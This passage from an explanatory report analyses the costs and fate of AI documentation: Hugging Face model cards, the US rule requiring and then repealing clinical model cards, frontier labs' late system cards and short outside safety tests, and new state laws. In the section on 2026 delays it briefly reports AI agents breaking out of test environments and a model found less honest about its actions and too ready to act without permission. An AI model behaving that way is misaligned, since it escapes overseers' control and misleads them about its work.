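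The environmental impact section of model cards is the closest thing on Hugging Face to a natural experiment in how the work of writing documentation affects how often it appears. In 2022, 639 cards had the section, but 542 of them appeared to come from AutoNLP and AutoTrain, two tools that build a model and write part of its card automatically. Developers had apparently added the section in some other way to the remaining 97, or 0.3% of all cards. The section became more than six times as common when tools removed almost all the work of writing it.

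The tools succeeded because they estimated the emissions as well as writing the section. Templates that supply only a heading have achieved less, as the many entries reading "More information needed" show. In December 2022 Hugging Face released a card-writing tool, new templates and a guidebook. Schölzel found that cards grew longer from about the middle of 2023, but he couldn't tell whether the release was the reason.

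Language models can now draft much of a model card. In 2023, *Unlocking Model Insights* tested several language models on questions that a card should answer, using research papers on 25 models, and they performed poorly. A year later, Liu and colleagues built a system that drafts a card from a model's research paper and code documentation. Human raters compared its cards with ones that Hugging Face staff had rewritten.

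| Rating by human judges (higher is better) | Human-written cards | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 1.92 | 7.28 | 5.24 |
| Accuracy | 6.66 | 6.56 | 4.51 |
| Understandability | 2.49 | 7.11 | 4.99 |

The best model matched the human writers on accuracy and wrote far more complete cards. However, the generated cards typically ran to more than 4,000 words, so the extra reading time may offset some of the time saved in writing them.

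In 2026, Toma and colleagues tested a newer system for generating model cards on 48 popular models with long, well-written cards. A panel of language models rated 26 of the 48 generated cards (54%) entirely correct, and most of the others had one faulty section out of about 34. Most errors were mismatches with the cited source, such as a wrong dataset size. The researchers didn't check the panel's ratings by hand. The generated cards were also worse when the system had no research paper to work from, as is the case for many models on Hugging Face.

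Drafting tools can't supply results for tests that nobody ran. Of the 48 original cards, 44 had no results for combinations of groups. Of the generated versions, 41 still had none, although the models were some of the best documented on the site. Automatic drafting saves most of the $40 writing cost, but a bias test still costs the same.

Rao and colleagues tried to fill the gap with risks that other people had already found. Their tool, RiskRAG, searches the 2,672 distinct risk sections and 649 reports of real AI incidents, then drafts a list of risks and remedies for a given model and use. They asked 50 developers to assess a model for use in hiring, and 74% preferred the tool's report to a standard card. In a second study, 115 developers, designers and media professionals chose between two models for tasks in the media industry, and the reports led them to choose more cautiously and give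 better reasons. People evidently use risk information when they are given it. A company can use a list compiled from other models' failures to decide what to test for, but it would still have to run the tests to find out how often its own hiring model makes those mistakes.

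## The US rule on model cards for clinical software, 2023 to 2026

Model cards on Hugging Face are voluntary, but since the start of 2025 the US government has required something similar from many makers of hospital software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, certifies electronic health record systems, which hold patients' notes, test results and prescriptions for hospitals and doctors. Certification is optional, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programs, and nearly all use it.

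ONC proposed the model card requirement in April 2023 and adopted it in a rule called HTI-1. In October 2026 it issued another rule, HTI-5, that removes the requirement. The agency published official estimates of the costs and benefits and took public comments, in which people argued about who read the model cards.

### What HTI-1 required

ONC published the final version of HTI-1 in January 2024 (ONC, 2024). Vendors didn't have to include predictive tools in their software, but those that did had to give users enough information to judge them. The law firm Mintz explains in *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that these tools learn relationships from training data and then produce a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. One such tool might warn nurses that a patient is developing sepsis, a life-threatening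 reaction to infection, and another might estimate which patients will soon be back in hospital.

That information consisted of 31 "source attributes". According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on the repeal, they covered who built and funded the tool, its intended use and patients, its known risks and limits, its training data, how the vendor had tested it, how well it worked, and how the vendor would maintain and monitor it. The original model card template included much the same information, apart from funding and monitoring, and people in the industry soon called the set of attributes a model card.

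The software also had to let a limited group of users write or revise these entries, according to the *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health-technology association. Vendors had to manage the risks of their predictive tools and publish information on how they did so. They had to comply from 31 December 2024, according to JD Supra's *Understanding ONC's Health AI Transparency and Risk Management Regulatory Framework*.

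ONC wanted hospitals to use the attributes to decide whether a tool was fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe. An older case suggests how they might do this. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in *Science* that a widely used program for selecting patients for extra care was far less likely to choose Black patients. The program used healthcare costs as a stand-in for medical need, and Black patients tended to have lower costs because they had less access to care. If a card states that a tool was trained to predict costs, a hospital can at least ask whether it wants to predict costs.

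### The original estimate

When the agency (then called ASTP/ONC) proposed the repeal in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), it restated its cost estimates for HTI-1. Building the required functions would take 2,200 to 4,600 hours. Keeping the source attributes current would take up to 1,085 hours a year, depending on how many tools the vendor supplied, and risk management would take up to 285 hours a year. The building work would cost between $306,000 and $639,000, and the two yearly tasks together up to about $190,000, at $139 an hour, the agency's 2025 figure for a software developer's wages and overheads.

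These sums are far larger than the $40 that Liang and colleagues calculated for writing a model card on Hugging Face. A Hugging Face card is a text file, while a certified vendor had to build the display into its product, prove that it met the federal specification and keep its contents current. The hours also covered other decision-support functions in the same part of the rule. Most of the expense was therefore in building and maintaining software rather than in writing down what the vendor already knew.

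The agency had expected the benefits to be even larger. It reasoned that hospitals would choose more accurate tools if they could compare them. It worked through two examples, sepsis and hospital admissions that good outpatient care could have prevented, and estimated that better sepsis detection alone would save up to $3 billion over ten years, or about $300 million a year. All of these benefits depended on someone at the hospital reading the attributes and choosing differently as a result.

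### The case for repeal

On 29 December 2025, the agency published its proposal to remove the duty, less than a year after the first software with source attributes reached hospitals. It justified the proposal partly by a change in presidential policy. The agency had defended HTI-1 by citing President Biden's executive orders on AI and on racial equity, but President Trump revoked both in January 2025, and a new order required agencies to review their actions under the old AI order. The agency noted, however, that it had first proposed the source attributes more than six months before Biden issued his AI order.

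The agency also gave practical reasons. Vendors had reported that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the information while caring for patients. The agency had "no publicly available evidence" that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened, recorded or changed a source attribute. It knew of no published research showing that the attributes had helped hospitals evaluate AI tools, and it concluded that the benefits forecast in HTI-1 were not materialising.

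The claim about clinicians came from a letter by the EHR Association, the trade body for makers of health-record software, whose members would save money from the repeal. The claim is still plausible, because a nurse who gets a sepsis alert has to decide what to do about the patient and is unlikely to read about validation data first.

The lack of evidence that anyone had used the attributes is less convincing. Health-record systems commonly log who opens each patient's file, so vendors could probably have counted how often users opened the cards, but the agency cited no such count. A low count might not mean much, because a hospital committee that reads a card once before buying a tool may affect the care of thousands of patients. Research on a rule's effects also usually takes more than a year to appear.

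The agency's reasons also included competition. HTI-1 bound the makers of certified software but not the many other technology companies that sell AI tools to hospitals, an imbalance that the EHR Association called "simply unacceptable". Either abolishing the duty or extending it to all of these companies would have removed the imbalance, but the agency said its legal powers were too limited to treat similar technologies alike.

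Finally, vendors had told the agency that the requirements were burdensome and held back innovation. The agency proposed to remove all 31 attributes, although it could have shortened the list. In the same proposal, it responded to another complaint about burden by narrowing a requirement. HTI-1 made vendors support predictive tools that used any item on a standard list of patient data, even telephone numbers, which few tools need. The agency proposed to shorten that list to the items that tools were likely to use.

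### What the repeal saves

News reports said HTI-5 would save about $1.5 billion, but that figure covers the whole rule, most of which has nothing to do with AI. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports the figure as $1.55 billion, the present value of saving $108.1 million a year forever, discounted at 7%. Dividing $108.1 million by 0.07 gives almost the same total.

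For the source attributes and risk management alone, the proposal gave a separate estimate, based on 232 certified products from 183 developers.

| Work that vendors would no longer do | Hours per product per year | Yearly saving, all products |
|---|---|---|
| Maintaining the certified functions | 211 to 442 | $6.8 million to $14.3 million |
| Updating source attributes and risk information | 0 to 1,370 | $0 to $44.2 million |
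| Total | 211 to 1,812 | $6.8 million to $58.4 million |

The top of the range is more than eight times the bottom, mainly because the agency didn't know how much updating vendors would otherwise do. The agency also assumed that yearly maintenance costs 12% of the original development work and that the repeal would save 80% of that. In explaining its general method, it acknowledged that it knew of no published evidence on what maintaining a certification costs.

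The estimated savings range from about $97 million to $835 million when discounted in the same way as the headline figure. They exclude the cost of building the functions, which vendors had already paid. Even so, the upper estimate of the yearly saving was the largest that the agency gave for any single certification requirement.

The agency expected the proposal to cost only the time that vendors and medical associations would spend reading the rule, which it valued at $284,132. It put no dollar value on the work that hospitals might have to do to replace the missing information, or on the better sepsis detection it had once forecast. If a fifth of that forecast improvement had occurred, it would have been worth more each year than the highest estimate of the savings. The economic case for the repeal therefore depends more on the claim that nobody used the cards than on what they cost.

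### Who reads a clinical model card

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, disputed that claim in a comment from the California Department of Justice (2026). In August 2022, his office began asking hospitals how they dealt with racial bias in the decision tools they bought. Many replied that they relied on the vendor's assurance that a tool was ethical and unbiased. Hospitals generally couldn't see how vendors had built their models, and reported that vendors often treated important details as proprietary. Some hospitals had removed race from the data but did not report checking whether this reduced the bias.

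These answers are good evidence that hospitals lacked the information, and they suggest that secrecy was one reason. They are weaker evidence that hospitals used the cards once they had them, because the inquiry began more than two years before vendors had to comply with HTI-1. Bonta also wrote that healthcare providers had told his office how important it was to get clear and complete information from vendors, but he didn't report how many had opened a source attribute.

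He also cited the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include hospitals, technology companies and universities. It surveyed its members in March 2025 and received more than 150 responses, about 90% of which rated transparency about AI as important. Support was particularly high for disclosing a model's limits and risks and for testing it for bias in real use. People who join such a coalition probably care more about the subject than most hospital managers do, and calling transparency important takes little effort. Bonta's stronger evidence is that 36 health systems, including Kaiser Permanente and UMass Memorial, had started using the coalition's own version of the model card. Setting this up takes staff time, so they probably intended to read the cards.

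According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of those who commented on the cards opposed the proposal to remove them. Some raised a more basic objection, pointing out that clinicians at the bedside had never been the main readers. The people who need a card are on the committees that choose, buy and oversee a hospital's software. They can use it before a tool goes live and later compare what the vendor promised with what the tool did.

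At least some hospitals seem to have worked this way. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, part of a guide for academic medical centres, lists the source attributes among the items a hospital should obtain before accepting a clinical AI tool. It also says that HTI-1 had led several major centres to adopt the model card as a standard format. The guide gives no numbers, and large teaching hospitals have more staff for such work than most hospitals. Still, this evidence undermines the agency's argument, because clinicians' behaviour during a shift reveals little about what a purchasing committee reads before the hospital accepts a tool.

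Neither side gave a count of how many people read the cards. The agency was probably right about clinicians, but it had too little evidence to conclude that the cards had no value to hospitals. Bonta argued that if some users found the cards hard to understand, ONC should improve them instead of dropping them. That would have been more cautious after only one year, though vendors would have had to keep paying for a document whose benefits nobody had measured.

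### The final rule

ONC released the final HTI-5 rule on 26 October 2026. It removes the source attributes, the duty to keep them up to date and the requirement for vendors to manage the risks of their predictive tools. *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress by its audit office, GAO, gives the effective date as 28 December 2026, though a few parts of the rule take effect on 1 January 2027. Vendors will have been under the duty for almost exactly two years.

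According to Nonalgorithmic, the agency acknowledged that transparency has value but said that clinicians rarely opened the cards and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. It also considered the safety of algorithms a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and for the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare. Many of the decision-support tools in health records fall outside the FDA's device reviews, so only the discrimination rule remains for them. Gayed (2026), in *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*, an investment newsletter that welcomed the rule, adds that ONC had seen no benefits that justified the cost and thought the duty fell on a fairly small group of developers.

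The comments changed the outcome on other subjects. The proposal would have removed 34 of the 60 certification requirements and revised seven. The final rule removes 14, revises seven and leaves 39 unchanged. It keeps all 13 privacy and security requirements, as most commenters wanted. Several of these concern logs, including tamper-resistant records of user activity and reports drawn from those records.

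Because commenters mostly opposed both removals, the contrast helps test what part cost played. The proposal had estimated that dropping all 13 privacy and security requirements would save $4.1 million to $8.1 million a year, with the three that deal most directly with audit logs accounting for only $0.9 million to $1.9 million of that. ONC kept the cheap records and dropped the potentially expensive ones, as expected if cost mattered. But the president had also ordered agencies to remove barriers to AI, and no such order applied to the security logs in particular, so this one decision can't separate the effect of cost from that of the president's order.

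Gayed argues instead that ONC kept federal rules for security features because buyers can't easily check those features, and left it to the market to decide how vendors explain their AI. By his account, healthcare providers feared that dropping the security requirements would leave them to verify the features themselves. Small and rural providers worried most, since they have the least power to get such features written into a contract. But the same reasoning applies to model cards, because buyers can't easily check a model's training data either, as the hospitals in California had reported.

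The EHR Association (2026) welcomed the final rule, which it said had adopted several of its recommendations. It expected the certification changes to help both the providers that use the software and the firms that develop it.

### Who now pays to find out

Hospitals will have to find the information the cards would have contained themselves, or go without it. Some can't go without it, because Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act requires healthcare providers to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, sex, age, disability or similar factors as inputs. Vendors know what the inputs are, but the certification program no longer requires them to disclose them, and hospitals are still responsible for finding out. Bonta made this point in a comment before ONC adopted the rule.

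Lower prices are unlikely to compensate hospitals for the extra work. In its earlier rules, the agency assumed that vendors might pass the cost of new requirements on to their customers, but for the repeal it assumed that they would mostly invest the savings in new technology rather than cut prices directly. Hospitals may therefore have helped pay for the cards through higher fees and may now pay again to replace them, although they would gain if the investment produced better software. In the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC also argues that cheaper certification will bring in more competitors and give providers more choice. More choice is of limited help, though, to providers who can't tell which tool works best.

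Whether the repeal saves money overall depends largely on how many hospitals share a vendor. At the top of the agency's range, a vendor spends 1,812 hours a year on a product's cards and related upkeep. If 100 hospitals use the product, that is about 18 hours per hospital, and the repeal wastes time overall if each hospital spends more than that replacing the information. A hospital could easily spend 18 hours on meetings, letters to the vendor and a test on its own patients. If only five clinics use the product, that is 362 hours per clinic, and the requirement looks much harder to justify.

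According to the agency's proposal, three companies, Epic, Oracle Health and MEDITECH, provide most of the electronic health records in use in the United States. Applying the rule only to vendors with many customers would have kept the information available to most hospitals and spared small developers the expense. That narrower rule would also have been economically sustainable, which a uniform rule may not be.

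Hospitals can still ask for the same facts by contract. Nonalgorithmic recommends that every purchase agreement require the 31 attributes, and require them again whenever the vendor updates the model. A large hospital group with a contract worth millions can probably insist on this. A rural hospital may have to accept the vendor's standard terms, and a hospital midway through a long contract has little to bargain with until renewal, since replacing a whole health-record system because the vendor won't describe one sepsis model would rarely make sense.

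Before the repeal, a hospital of any size could demand the documentation by pointing out that a vendor without it was breaking the certification rules. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1* advises hospitals that such a vendor is passing its risk on to them. From 28 December, hospitals will have to negotiate for the documentation, and no certification rule will override a vendor's claim that it contains trade secrets.

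Unlike a published card, a contract can give the hospital a claim for damages if the vendor's figures turn out to be false. In 2024, for example, the attorney general of Texas settled with a healthcare AI company accused of making false claims about its products to providers. But to enforce such a contract term, the hospital would need its own records to discover that the figures were wrong.

The vendor's duty to monitor its tools after delivery also ends in December, so hospitals will have to do more of that work themselves. Nonalgorithmic advises them to log which alerts staff override and which outputs they reverse. Its example is a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians who reviewed the rest approved more than half of them, raising the share to 84%. The public learned of this only because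 the government had kept records and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained them through a lawsuit.

A log of this kind can reveal errors that no vendor would put on a model card, but it starts only once the tool is in use on patients. It also won't show which people the vendor left out of the training data, and analysing it takes specialist staff that small hospitals may not have.

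Some vendors will probably keep supplying model cards. In a short blog post, *HHS AI Rule Shifts Evaluation Risk to Hospitals*, Yesil (2026) reports that Epic has promised to do so voluntarily, but he reports no such commitment from smaller developers. This difference is to be expected, since Epic can spread the cost over far more customers. Epic also has a reputation to protect. It overhauled its sepsis model in 2022 after critics complained of false alarms, and its customers have reason to ask how well the new one works.

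The repeal will also provide better evidence about cost than the rule did. Vendors have already built the screens that display the attributes, so keeping them costs little, and most of the possible saving comes from no longer updating the attributes. If cost was the real obstacle, many vendors will leave their cards up and let them slowly go out of date, as often happens on Hugging Face. If vendors instead take the cards down, secrecy or fear of liability would be a better explanation.

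## Safety tests and system cards under release deadlines

For the makers of hospital software, the main burden of documentation was staff time. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which build the most capable general-purpose models, can easily afford the staff, but they are short of time before a release, when an unfinished safety test or system card can delay a product while rivals launch theirs.

### Three cases from spring 2025

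On 11 April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 but sometimes less than a week for newer models, which one current tester called "reckless". The newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the matter, who also said that tests had become less thorough and had fewer resources, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Two of these summaries link the cuts to competition. The sources were anonymous, and testers usually want more time, but the report is harder to dismiss because it had eight sources.

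Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most advanced model, on 25 March 2025 (Promptfoo, *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, 2025). On 2 April, a spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before release and that a model card was "forthcoming". Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported that there was still no card a week later. The article also noted that, earlier that year, OpenAI had published the system card for its Deep Research tool weeks late.

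The first version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated 16 April, 22 days after the model's launch. In it, Google said it publishes one detailed technical report per model family, once the family is generally available. An AI governance expert quoted in Kahn and Nolan's *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (2025) called the card "meager". According to Dataconomy's *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (2025), another critic, Peter Wildeford, said the card contained so little information and came so late that it was impossible to verify Google's public safety commitments.

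A longer report followed in late June, about three months after the launch. In August, British lawmakers accused Google of a breach of trust over the delay. The company replied that outside testers, including the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), had checked the model, as Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson said the model was not a "frontier model" (one at the limit of what AI can do) and would not get its own card, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). OpenAI also argued that the model introduced no new ways of interacting with it, according to *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*. But the company had advertised GPT-4.1 as better than some of its existing models, particularly at programming.

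Some safety scores were public by the time GPT-4.1 reached ChatGPT in May. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT* reports that the model scored 0.96 on resisting human-written prompts meant to bypass its safeguards, but 0.23 on an academic test of the same kind, where it trailed the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

Release-date pressure plausibly explains why Google's card was late. Google says it had finished testing before the launch, so it postponed only writing up the results and approving the text. It could have lost three weeks of sales and attention by waiting for the card, but it could also have drafted the card during testing.

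Time pressure is a weaker explanation for GPT-4.1's missing system card. If OpenAI could supply scores within a month, it could have published a short card in May. The poor score on the academic test gave it a reason not to draw attention to the results, though there is no direct evidence that this was the motive. OpenAI may simply have applied its own definition of a frontier model, which let it decide when it had to publish a report.

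### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025) measures more broadly what companies disclose about foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many uses. The index has 100 indicators, each worth one point if the company discloses enough. Of these, 34 cover the resources used to build the model, such as data and computing power; 30 cover the model and its release, including safety tests; and 36 cover its use after release.

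The researchers scored 13 companies. Seven submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public sources. Two people independently scored every company on every indicator, agreed in 89.4% of cases and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could then correct or add to the record, which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

The final average was 40.69, with scores from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM. The 2024 average was 58, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because only nine indicators stayed the same. Another 55 were new, and the researchers adapted the other 36 from old ones, often making them stricter. For example, a company earned a point in 2024 for any clear description of several capabilities, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

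The researchers had also changed how they gathered information. All 14 companies in the 2024 index had submitted their own reports. The seven that did so in 2025 averaged about 54, close to the 2024 average of 58, while the other six averaged 25. Companies willing to write a report are probably more open already, so this gap doesn't prove that the new method caused the fall. Either way, the drop in the average from 58 to 41 is a poor measure of how much any one company changed.

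Some companies clearly became less open. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports that Meta's transparency score fell from 60 to 31. Google lost only six points and Amazon two under the same new criteria, so stricter criteria can't account for all of Meta's loss.

Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and reported the results at launch. Only IBM gave enough detail for outsiders to repeat its risk tests. Wan and colleagues explain that capability results help sell a model, while risk results may invite lawsuits.

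The startups Writer and AI21 Labs scored 72 and 66, while Google scored 41 and OpenAI 35, so a shortage of money doesn't explain the scores. The three highest scorers mainly sell to businesses, which need to know what they are building on and can switch suppliers. Time may matter more than money. One company that declined to take part said its team was too busy to prepare a report, though this also reflected the company's choice about what its staff should work on.

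### Missing reports in 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and the more expensive GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026, but the system card covered only Thinking. Parv Mahajan and a co-author pointed this out in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026), and noted that OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 Pro the same way in December. Readers objected that a Pro version is probably the same model run several times, with software choosing the best answer, in which case tests of the underlying model would cover both versions.

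The corrected post keeps its main complaint, because the combined system can do more than the model alone. OpenAI had itself tested the Pro version of GPT-5 for biological risks, reasoning that the extra computing could improve its results.

A similar dispute arose over Google's Deep Think, a mode for difficult reasoning problems. Google updated it on 12 February 2026, and the new version scored 84.6% on one reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised new safety evaluations after any material increase in performance. It first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that it had run further evaluations. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own card. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* infers that Deep Think had been running on the new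 model all along.

| Release | Safety report | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25 March 2025 | Model card, 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| GPT-4.1, 14 April 2025 | No system card | Some scores after about a month |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, 11 December 2025 | No card of its own | None published by March 2026 |
| Deep Think update, 12 February 2026 | Card for Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 days, if it was the same model |
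| GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March 2026 | Card for GPT-5.4 Thinking only | No delay for the related model |

The debate had moved from the late publication of system cards to what counts as a new model. A company that releases updates and variants every few weeks can save a lot of work by treating them as existing models.

The delay in days is a less useful measure for xAI and the main Chinese developers. In the 2025 index, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not report risk tests when they released their flagship models. A Future of Life Institute comparison, *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), includes a 22-page technical report from one developer that contains no safety evaluations.

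### How long outside testers get

Companies rarely say how long their own staff spend on tests, but some system cards and testers' reports state how long outside testers had. miclchen collected these figures using an AI model and spot-checked them for *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. METR and SecureBio, which appear in the list, are independent testing organisations.

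| Model | Release | Time for outside testers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Recruitment of testers began about 7 months before release |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | About 2.5 months before release |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 6 days (METR) |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 7 days (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 weeks (METR) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 8 days (UK AISI) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3 working days (UK AISI) |
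| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 8 days (SecureBio) |

The figures broadly support the *Financial Times* report, though they suggest that the big reduction came before 2025. They don't show a steady decline, since METR had longer with GPT-5 than with the two earlier OpenAI models. The testers also differ from row to row, and many companies disclose no duration. The only entry for Google is "a number of weeks", for a model from early 2024.

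Under the code of practice for the EU AI Act, at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most serious risks. Few recent tests lasted nearly that long. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 73 days after Opus 4.5, so a four-week test would have taken more than a third of the time between them. Apollo Research, another outside tester, gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because developing the experiments it needed would have taken too long.

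Outside testing thus did not keep pace with releases, at least for these models. The companies' own testing may have kept up better, but outsiders would need dates and staffing figures to check.

### What tests and delays cost

Mahajan and his co-author accidentally ran a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of a cheaper version, and that one benchmark cost them $6,000. They say cost is the main obstacle to having an independent team test every major model on its release day. A large developer would find $6,000 trivial. IBM told the index that one of its small models cost about $10 million to build, and the largest models cost far more.

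A delay costs a large developer much more than the tests. Suppose a new model would earn a company an extra $2 million in profit a day. A hundred benchmark runs at $6,000 each would cost $600,000, but delaying release by three weeks for testing would cost $42 million in lost profit, or 70 times as much. In the earlier decision rule, the cost of delay now makes up nearly all of *c*. The company can cut this cost by testing while engineers finish the product, but later changes may make the results out of date.

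Two companies nevertheless accepted delays in autumn 2026, after a summer in which AI agents broke out of test environments. On 28 September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch by October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was more capable than its predecessors, but that internal tests found it less honest about what it had done and too ready to act without permission. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces new safety*).

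On 30 November Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its newest model while it improved its safeguards. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of "costly delays" without giving a figure, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). The company had also given outside evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, "employee-like access" to its models.

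These delays show that a company can postpone a release when it expects a bad release to cost it more than a late one, but they don't show that the industry has slowed down. Earlier in November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei also writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that rivals became interested in the practice when candidates told them this was why. He has an obvious stake in this account, but if he is right, careful testing helps a company hire scarce researchers, which raises *b* in the decision rule and partly offsets the cost.

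A company controls what goes into its safety reports, however long they are. Ball (2026) points out in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* that Anthropic's model cards and risk reports already run to hundreds of pages, yet Amodei conceded in September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Evaluators who work inside the company can look for what the reports leave out, provided they are free to publish what they find.

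### Can automated tests save the time?

OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and so needed less time. This is reasonable for tests with fixed questions and answers that software can mark. A company can run thousands of them overnight and repeat them on each new version, which human testers could not do in six months. Mahajan and his co-author recommend a similar system for outsiders, which would run a large set of existing tests as soon as a model comes out.

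Automation helps less with tests that nobody has designed yet. Apollo had difficulty with Opus 4.6 because testing it required new experiments, and running old ones faster would not have helped.

The transparency index includes a small comparison of automated and human work, though on searching documents rather than testing models. Wan and colleagues had an AI agent look for disclosures by the six companies that hadn't submitted reports, a task that took their team weeks. On average per company, the agent found information the team had missed on 13 indicators and missed information the team had found on eight. But it also returned irrelevant material that looked relevant, and experts had to check everything. It did worst on questions that required a close reading of a few long documents.

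The agent therefore saved time without replacing the experts, and combining the two gave the best results. Safety testing may work similarly, but this is harder to check because nobody has a complete list of a model's dangerous behaviours to compare the test results with. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra shows that its 2026 tests could catch serious faults before release. It doesn't show how many faults a short test misses, and some have been found only after release. To support the claim that quality hasn't suffered, a developer could run its old, slow process and its new one on the same model and publish what each found.

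### What state laws now require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes part of this voluntary practice mandatory. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its full requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. By the time they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. They may redact trade secrets, but must explain why and keep the full text for five years.

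Publishing a report three weeks after launch, as Google did in 2025, would now break the law if the model were above the computing threshold. The threshold also means that companies can no longer decide for themselves what a frontier model is, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1. Companies can still argue about what counts as a substantial modification, a question that also came up with Deep Think and the Pro models.

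New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers above the same revenue threshold to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

Voluntary promises worked only in part. Twenty companies agreed to publish safety policies under a commitment from a 2024 summit in Seoul, but METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted just 12 companies with published policies in December 2025. A shared legal duty should help companies that delay a release to finish a safety report, because their rivals can no longer get ahead by skipping theirs. But this works only if the duty covers those rivals too. Developers below the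 revenue threshold are exempt from the fullest duties, just as many sellers of hospital AI were not covered by the federal rule on model cards.

The laws also let companies choose how much to test. SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own framework but sets no minimum testing time. A company can comply by publishing a report on time after only three days of tests, so it can now gain a competitive advantage by shortening the tests instead of skipping the report. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which rates safety practices rather than disclosure, fits this prediction. It found that five leading developers had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or clear rules on who decides.

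Fines are a weak deterrent. The maximum under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and the smallest developer subject to the law's full requirements has revenue of about $1.4 million a day. New York's law also caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million. A company that expects a new model to bring in several million dollars a day could treat the fine as a cost of launching on time, though a public lawsuit might hurt it more.

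Amodei wants legislation to go further and cover testing, audits and the pace of development. According to CyberScoop, he favours barring companies from training and deploying new models until they have matching safeguards. Such a rule would make rivals wait too, so it would address the cost of delay more directly than a duty to publish. It would also suit a company that already tests more than its competitors. Someone would have to decide when the safeguards were good enough.

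Companies might respond to strict rules by launching elsewhere first. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* found that developers delayed or withheld 11% of model releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, relative to the United States. Regulation is only one possible reason, and most releases arrived on time. Delaying a launch in California would be harder, since several of the largest developers have their headquarters there.

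The Illinois audits may do more than the fines to protect the underlying records. A company can publish a summary without keeping its raw test results in good order, but if it expects an auditor every year, it knows that someone will ask for them. The audits therefore raise *q* in the decision rule from a remote possibility to near certainty for whatever the auditor examines. But if auditors ask only whether the company followed its own framework, a company with a vague framework will have to prove very little.

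## Fast model serving and the ability to reproduce an output

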